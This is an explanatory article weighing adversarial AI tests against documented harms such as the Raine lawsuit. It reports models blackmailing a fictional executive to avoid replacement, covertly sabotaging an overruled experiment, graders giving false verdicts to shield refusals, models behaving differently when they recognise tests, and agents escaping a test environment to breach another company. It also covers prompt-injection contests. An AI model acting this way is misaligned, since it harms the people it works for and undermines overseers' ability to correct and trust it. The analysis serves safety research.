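# How to prioritise AI risks: adversarial demonstrations and documented harms to users

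## What are the two kinds of evidence, and what decisions depend on them?

Prioritising AI risks means deciding which harms from artificial intelligence, actual or possible, to address first with money, engineering effort and law. Decision-makers rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. An adversarial demonstration is a test in which researchers try to make an AI system cause or assist harm, under conditions they set up. A documented harm is damage to identifiable people or organisations, recorded after it happened, in which an AI system reportedly played a part. The two kinds of evidence tend to support different top priorities, and since 2023 researchers, companies and campaigners have argued in public about which should count for more.

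Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a much-discussed test in *Agentic misalignment* in June 2025. Its researchers gave language models access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Most of the 16 models tested used the affair to blackmail him in at least some runs. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. It offered the result as an "early warning" of what AI agents might do once companies give them more autonomy and less supervision.

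Two months later Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Their lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The parents offer their son's death as evidence about a product already on sale. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

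The researchers controlled the situation in the blackmail test, so the cause is fairly clear, but there was no victim. In the Raine case, the parties dispute what caused the harm to the victim.

### Risk, harm, hazard and incident

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks and legal instruments. It treats risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In the OECD's example, repeated in its *Name it to tame it*, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district, even if the explosion is no more likely. Actual harm is a risk that has materialised.

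Under these definitions, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that almost caused harm. A death makes an incident serious, and a serious incident becomes a disaster when it disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its ability to cope. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the same definitions of incident and hazard in its common reporting form.

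The word "indirectly" sets a low bar for causation. If ChatGPT contributed at all to Adam Raine's death, the death would count as a serious incident, whatever its other causes. The hazard category is even looser. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which sorts news stories automatically, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The hazards included interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction and an AI-enabled cyberattack on two Greek ministries that defenders stopped before it did damage. "Near miss" is worth keeping as a separate term because it distinguishes real attacks like this one from talk about the future.

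### What a system can do, tends to do and actually does

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail or do harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In an AI misuse test, the tester plays a malicious user. In a misbehaviour test, the tester gives the model an innocent task in a difficult situation and watches for harmful acts by the model itself. Anthropic's blackmail study was a misbehaviour test, because nobody in it asked the model for blackmail.

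People can easily misread what such a test measures. A family dog has teeth and can bite, which is its capability. Its propensity is how likely it is to bite in a given situation. It may be quite likely to bite when a stranger corners it over its food and very unlikely to do so otherwise. The prevalence of biting is how often it bites in ordinary life, say per thousand walks. A trainer who corners the dog to see if it will snap learns something about how it reacts to being cornered, but very little about how often it bites in ordinary life.

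Anthropic's researchers cornered the models in much this way. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody senior could step in. Claude Opus 4 then resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The figure is a propensity in one constructed situation. Anthropic itself reports that models preferred ethical means when they had them. To get from propensity to prevalence takes one more quantity:

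prevalence = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation arises × the propensity in that situation)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a situation like the one in the test came up once in every ten million sessions. A propensity of 96% would then give a prevalence of just under one in ten million. A billion sessions would still produce about 96 blackmail attempts, so dozens of people could be harmed even at this tiny rate. The test measures the propensity but not how often the situation arises.

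Documented harms are a count of outcomes. Turning that count into a rate requires the number of uses or users among which the harms occurred, and often only the company has that number.

### Three contrasts in one dispute

Whether a harm has happened yet, whether anyone is trying to cause it, and how large it is are three separate questions. People who argue about tests and harms often treat them as one, contrasting speculative catastrophes staged by researchers with the everyday troubles of real users.

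Whether a harm is documented is a separate question from whether an adversary caused it. Fraud can be both documented and adversarial. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who fell for a scam involving a fake Brad Pitt. Slowly growing dependence might be neither. Over years, many people might come to rely on chatbots for judgement or company in ways that harm them, with no attacker and no single event to report. Some plaintiffs already allege dependence in their own cases, but dependence across society remains a conjecture.

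| | Someone is trying to cause or provoke harm | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | Deepfake fraud, such as the fake Brad Pitt scam | The death of a user after long conversations with a chatbot, as the Raines allege |
| **Hypothetical** | Blackmail by an AI agent in a staged company | Slow growth of dependence on chatbots across a population |

Each of the four cells can include both small and large harms. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, diets and self-injury. The chatbot usually gave warnings, but Fortune (2025) reports that it went on to produce detailed plans once the researchers said the request was for a school project or presentation. This adversarial test concerned harm to one child at a time. Some recorded harms affect many people at once. The OECD monitor lists an AI-assisted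 breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, compromised 125,000 documents and led to temporary shutdowns of public services. The breach still falls far short of any usual threshold for a catastrophe.

Keeping the contrasts separate matters because each invites a different objection, and answering one does not answer the others. A critic who says a test was rigged is questioning its ecological validity, meaning how closely its conditions match real use. A real case of the same behaviour would largely answer that objection, but it would not show that the behaviour is common or that it could hurt more than a few people.

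### Who has to decide

Researchers choose what to study, companies choose what to test and fix before they release a model, and governments choose what to regulate. They don't all need the same strength of proof. A researcher who pursues a far-fetched scenario risks wasting a year or two, so a single striking test may be reason enough to start. A company loses sales if it holds back a model, but if the Raines win their lawsuit, it may have to pay damages for releasing one it should have held back. A legislature's rules also bind firms whose products have hurt nobody, so it can reasonably ask for more than one laboratory result. But it also has the most to lose by waiting if the harm turns out to be irreversible.

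The ranking of risks changes with the evidence. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers mention in their model documentation, the risks that academic and industry frameworks list, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The largest share of the incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both developers and researchers had stressed less. Researchers had concentrated on governance, societal impacts and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents.

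Researchers may overlook ordinary fraud because it seems dull or depends on unpredictable people, or they may be looking, as forecasters should, at harms that haven't happened yet and so can't appear in news reports. Either could explain that gap, and the comparison alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The letters of 2023

The disagreement became public soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, take over all the jobs, or put humanity at risk of losing control of its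 civilisation. They wanted protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on the builder.

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's outlook to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. They called for regulation that forces companies to disclose training data and model designs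 and holds them accountable for what their products generate.

The two documents overlap more than their tone suggests. Both call for ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and for developers to bear responsibility for harm. They differ on whether the regulator should look first at the next model or at the conduct of the firms selling the current one.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* made the case for looking ahead in one sentence, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.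 His point is sound, since a lack of recorded harm can't prove that there is no danger, but it doesn't show that this danger is likely.

Critics responded much as they had in March. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype" and a distraction from concrete harms (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*). An essay in Scientific American named wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

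Many people wanted attention paid to both present harms and future risks. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, on behalf of a policy group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future hazards. Hendrycks had also said that the world must address immediate risks as well as extinction. By October 2023 the Future of Life Institute had signed a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". In its March 2026 declaration, the institute warned of power concentrating in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and colleagues had made the same complaint about the industry three years earlier.

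### Where the positions stand in late 2026

The heads of AI companies are now calling for a slower pace. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned of "serious" risks, Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly", and Musk referred to his 2014 remark that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The statements followed a safety researcher's resignation and several disclosures of cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out on their own. In one attack, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's testers had removed safeguards on purpose to find the agents' limits, but this adversarial demonstration ended up harming a company outside the test.

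Independent experts still disagree about what follows from the evidence. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that he gives some credence to AI escaping human control but is very uncertain whether systems can improve themselves in a runaway loop. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thinks extinction gets attention out of proportion to its likelihood, because shortages of chips and good data hold the technology back. He is much more worried about a malicious person using a model to help build a biological weapon than about a model acting on its own.

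The number of lawsuits has grown since then. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge brought together 13 cases against OpenAI early in the year, including the Raines'. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer in two of the new cases, called them "further evidence that the AI arms race must be stopped". Complaints about the speed of that race now come both from lawyers for dead and injured users and from executives of the competing companies, including Altman, who is personally a defendant in the Raines' case.

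## What do tests of AI misbehaviour show?

Much of the evidence that AI agents might act against the people they work for comes from misbehaviour tests. In these tests, "blackmail" and "sabotage" refer to messages and commands that a model produces. One point in dispute is whether there is anything like an intention behind them.

### The blackmail study of 2025

In the June 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers had each model play "Alex", an agent that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, they told Alex to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the company was moving to a more global outlook, and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared this outlook. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

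The researchers developed this script by trial and error, revising the prompts for two of their own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, to make harmful behaviour more likely. They also blocked alternatives that a decent employee might try. They ruled out persuasion and an appeal to the board, and implied that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him, so that getting him dismissed would not help. They wanted any misbehaviour to take the form of a single act that they could count and compare across models.

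The study's opening chart shows five models from five companies. In 100 runs each, their blackmail rates ranged from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Rates varied more across all 16 models tested. GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Qwen3 in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so until the researchers added a little to its prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. A quarter of the models therefore blackmailed in 15% of runs or fewer, and the opening chart includes none of them.

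The control conditions are more informative than the headline rates because they show that threats and conflicting goals did cause the misbehaviour, and that models differ in which of the two triggers it. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, but left the affair in the emails, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept the threat but gave the replacement the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, whereas GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 80% to about zero. To test a conflict over goals alone, the researchers used another scenario, in which a supposed rival firm asked for secret defence blueprints. All 16 models leaked them, in 4% to 100% of runs, even though the emails included a guarantee that nobody would shut the model down.

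Direct instructions reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when it was told not to use people's private affairs as leverage, among other prohibitions. In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Nine of the ten models compared did so in at least some runs.

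Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time and did not expect these scenarios to be common. Reports of real misbehaviour by agents, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, came later.

### The comparison with ape language research

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which came from inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on AI safety. It compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers or users do not share.

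The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for the same success with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Much of the rest of Nim's signing looked more or less random, and continued until somebody gave him food. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

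Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. Their first criticism is that much of it relies on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretends to be blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack proper comparisons. In one, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess, but their definition of a "hack" included merely unexpected moves, which a model that plays badly would also make.

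The objection about theory is more fundamental. If researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also tell it to shut down, the instructions conflict, and we should expect some wavering. Summerfield and colleagues imagine an experiment with the same structure, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and sometimes recommends that one instead. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, and they argue that the behaviour in the real tests often seems menacing because of the cover story. They also argue that elaborate scenarios, such as the blackmail one, invite the behaviour that researchers then report.

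Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to language that attributes intent to models, such as Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They argue that a language model can take on many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster, and that the performance is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

These criticisms apply only in part to the blackmail study. The charge of relying on anecdote is mostly wrong, since Anthropic ran each model 100 times and released its code, and the study also had controls. But the complaint that the scenarios invite misbehaviour is fair, and Anthropic had already conceded much of it. Its researchers wrote that placing the important facts side by side may have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may be inclined to use a detail, such as an affair, because the scenario mentions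 it.

The control conditions can't show whether the model was protecting itself or continuing a thriller. Removing the threat of replacement takes away both the motive for self-protection and the plot, so the model would stop blackmailing in either case. Later work at Anthropic favours the thriller explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 models had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on how AI systems behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

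That supports the critics' view about intent, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an agent with a real email account can send a real threat while playing a part, and the person who receives it is no better off. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model that only follows instructions poses less risk because people can tell it what to do. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs when it was instructed not to, which is evidence against relying on instructions, at least where one competes with another.

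### What a contrived test is good for

Defenders of such tests say they expose failures before anyone is hurt. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, added that the blackmail study pushed the models less hard than earlier studies had. In one earlier experiment, researchers told models that nothing mattered except their goal. In the blackmail study, Anthropic never told the model to put its goal above everything else, and in some versions it gave the model no goal at all.

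One repeatable counterexample, even from an artificial scenario, refutes the general claim that safety training stops these models from blackmailing people. Salib's defence therefore shows that contrived tests have some value, but not that they reveal much about ordinary behaviour. He accepts that the results do not necessarily mean that 96% of real email agents would try to blackmail their managers, because many of the models would have tried persuasion first if the emails had not ruled it out.

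Salib is less convincing when he says that comparable situations arise frequently in the real world, such as whenever a company moves to a new model. Companies often replace models, but for the test situation to recur, the old model must also learn of the planned replacement, hold compromising information about the person responsible, be able to act without supervision, and see no better option. Each extra condition makes the combination rarer. Crash tests for cars are also artificial, but their designers can learn from accident records which collisions are common, whereas nobody had such records for AI agents in 2025.

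Summerfield and colleagues also consider and reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the possible consequences are so grave. They say the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone reads the data. This seems right about what to believe, but a company may still reasonably act on a small chance of something terrible, provided it admits that the chance is small or unknown.

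The best argument for the blackmail test is that it helped Anthropic find a gap in its safety training without anyone being harmed. Kutasov and colleagues traced the failure to this gap. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. That training had worked well enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to an agent with an email account.

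### Progress on the original test

To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in the tests. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each offers the model a tempting way to misbehave. Training on around 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave reduced the average misbehaviour rate across three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

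Another set of examples worked as well or better with far less text. In these, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Nothing in them resembled an AI agent threatened with replacement, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to untested situations.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the whole set of agentic misalignment tests. A low score is weak evidence of good behaviour when a model has practised on near-copies of the test, and after such practice the test can no longer detect the underlying fault. Opus 4.5's zero is better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues do not treat it as a guarantee because their tests cover only a handful of situations.

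### The follow-up of summer 2026

Researchers soon found new failures in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in newer models from six companies. In their sabotage scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on another model because it thinks the experiment would wrong that model, but its human colleagues have overruled it. The scenario tests whether the agent then carries out the work, refuses openly, or interferes.

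The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting the work as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run. The other ten models produced no covert sabotage in 200 runs.

Open interference was much more common. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered or blocked the work in eight more runs and told the team. Nine other models each did the same in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs. An employer would not want this either, but people can correct a change they know about.

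Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for failures on purpose and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different script might have produced a failure in one of the ten models that had none. They say twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank models. They describe their cases as early warning signs for the real world.

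Another of their experiments comes close to what the critics had asked for in 2025. Companies often use one model to grade another, and the researchers tested whether a grader would give a false verdict to protect behaviour it approved of. They gave graders transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt stated that a "yes" would have that effect, the figure was 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must account for the difference.

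The result is also relevant to the sabotage figures, because an AI grader, GPT-5.5, sorted those runs into covert, open and harmless. GPT-5.5 erred much less often in the grading experiment, in 11.1% of attempts. But the researchers caution that the gap between companies' models may not hold elsewhere, because the transcripts involved values that Claude models were especially likely to defend. Their error margins for the sabotage runs do not account for the grader's mistakes.

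### Models that recognise a test

Every result so far rests on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts doubt on this assumption. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues thought "awareness" was too strong a word for this. They pointed out that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

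Models have since given more direct signs that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers so, and Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 the same autumn, it withheld the full results of its blackmail tests. The model had identified the scenarios as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real emergencies, according to release documents quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

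A model may also register a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examines patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular words. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as the model read the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed Kyle in the normal version of the test. When researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being tested, it did so in about 7% of runs according to Lynch and colleagues.

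So part of Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended on its recognising the test. The model still behaved well in the other 93% of runs, and if the suppression worked fully, it did so without that recognition. Nobody can be sure that the suppression did work fully, or that the intervention disturbed nothing else, and the finding may not apply to Opus 4.5.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. If this were always so, testers could treat each measured rate of misbehaviour as a minimum. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The model's own statements determined which runs were compared, so the stated belief may not have caused the difference.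 *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that changed the information directly. Telling Claude Fable 5.2, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which it took forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task environment.

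In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled similar decisions in actual use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, while giving it a false purpose moved them in the other. The gap between tests and actual use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

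The bias can therefore go in either direction, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. Lynch and colleagues had the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than for any other model. The model covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

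The problem of test awareness is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, an AI grader with access to readings of the model's internal activity linked signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. The figures for three slightly older models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

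### From a test result to a rate in use

Even if a model behaved in the sabotage test exactly as it would in the same situation at work, the results would still be uncertain because the samples are small. The amount of uncertainty is easy to calculate.

For 11 cases of covert sabotage in 20 runs, the observed rate is 55%. Lynch and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. With observed rate p, number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

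(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 20, the result is 0.54 ± 0.20, or about 34% to 74%. If the same situation arose a million times, Gemini 3.1 Pro would secretly sabotage the work about 340,000 to 740,000 times.

If a test finds no covert sabotage in 200 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 200 clean runs in a row is (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A million such situations could therefore produce anywhere from zero to about 15,000 acts of covert sabotage.

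The 1.5% bound applies to the average of the ten models, each of which had only 20 runs. For any one model, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A company choosing one of the ten for its research would therefore have much weaker evidence about that model than 200 clean runs of it would provide.

These results describe how the model behaves once the situation has arisen. Estimating how often it misbehaves in use requires multiplying the test's rate by the chance that the situation arises, which the test does not measure. The table does this for a billion working sessions, using three guesses for that chance.

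| How often the situation arises | Situations in a billion sessions | Covert sabotage if the model acts 34–74% of the time | Covert sabotage if it acts 0–1.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 1,000,000 | 340,000 to 740,000 | 0 to 15,000 |
| Once in a million | 1,000 | 340 to 740 | 0 to 15 |
| Once in a billion | 1 | 1 or none | Almost certainly none |

Sampling error changes the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro by a factor of about two, while the guess about how often the situation arises changes them by a factor of a million. Running the test 2,000 times instead of 20 would greatly narrow the first range but not the second. A model with a low rate of misbehaviour can also do more total damage than one with a high rate, if people put it in such situations often enough.

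Even assuming a million situations "like this one" is generous, because all 20 runs used the same script and the interval only describes what would happen if somebody ran that script again. A real dispute between an agent and its managers would differ in many details, some of which might matter. Lynch and colleagues saw this in a scenario about leaking a company's secrets. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked more often with earlier drafts of the script than with the final draft, which produced no leaks in 20 runs.

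The missing factor has to come from records of use, which the companies hold, not from better scripts. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and its agents' behaviour in production. After real incidents that it had not anticipated in its pre-release tests, Anthropic said that building tests that give a representative picture of a model in use is "an open research problem".

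## What do tests of misuse show?

A misuse test begins with a person who wants to do harm, so there is no need to settle whether the model intended harm. The risk depends on whether that person can get past the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse) and whether the model's help would then make any difference. A model whose safeguards are easy to bypass still poses little danger if it only repeats what the person could have found with a search engine.

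### Attack competitions

Most of the figures on safeguards come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI agent text that makes it break its operator's rules. In a direct attack, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants the text in something, such as an email, that the agent will read later while working for somebody else.

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest of this kind in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Indirect attacks worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, and attacks succeeded against every model in every category of forbidden behaviour. The agents ran in closed environments with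 simulated tools and were not products in use, so the medical records that one of them disclosed did not belong to a real patient.

That November, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass safeguards about half the time. The chart behind this figure shows rates that AI developers reported and cites the Gray Swan competition paper as its source, so the figure is not a second, independent finding. The chart also shows the rate falling from one generation of models to the next.

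Newer figures vary widely. Those in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
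| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | Average rate | 3.77% |

The table's 0% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 come from testing the same model in two settings, so either figure alone is misleading. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is fairer because the test and the number of attempts were the same, and it suggests real progress. Safeguards added around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

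The number of attempts also needs care. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so attempts aren't independent, presumably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist nearly every attempt. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing one of the resistant scenarios. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose agent does one narrow job, but less so for a company with agents in hundreds of different jobs, because the attacker can choose among them.

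### Counting attacks and counting harms

Nobody lost money or data in the 62,000 successful attacks. The total also depends heavily on how many people took part and how hard they tried. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so doubling the prize money might have doubled the number of successful attacks without any change in the agents.

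A rate per attempt is therefore more useful than a total. In that contest, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a good reason to prefer Claude for reading email from strangers. But to estimate the number of victims, we would also need to know how many criminals are trying, how many of the agents they reach have access to anything worth stealing, and how often something else, such as a bank's fraud check, stops the theft.

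In tests of harmful advice, whether a successful attack could lead to harm depends on what the model's answer contains. A researcher claimed in 2026 to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model, and that the rest was general, already public information that gave no meaningful help towards real harm. The distinction is fair, since a forbidden answer isn't necessarily useful, but it also suits Anthropic, which was judging its own product.

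### Do real attackers behave like contestants?

Security researchers were arguing about this before chatbots became widespread. In the 2010s many of them studied "adversarial examples", images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a computer misread them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few papers described an attacker who would need such images. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They examined fraudulent web pages that had slipped past a commercial detector and found simple, low-effort tricks rather than the mathematical optimisation that dominated the academic literature.

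Part of this objection is now weaker. Older attacks often required doctoral-level expertise and a copy of the model. Contestants in Gray Swan's competitions wrote most of their attacks in ordinary language, without access to the model's internals, and a criminal can do the same.

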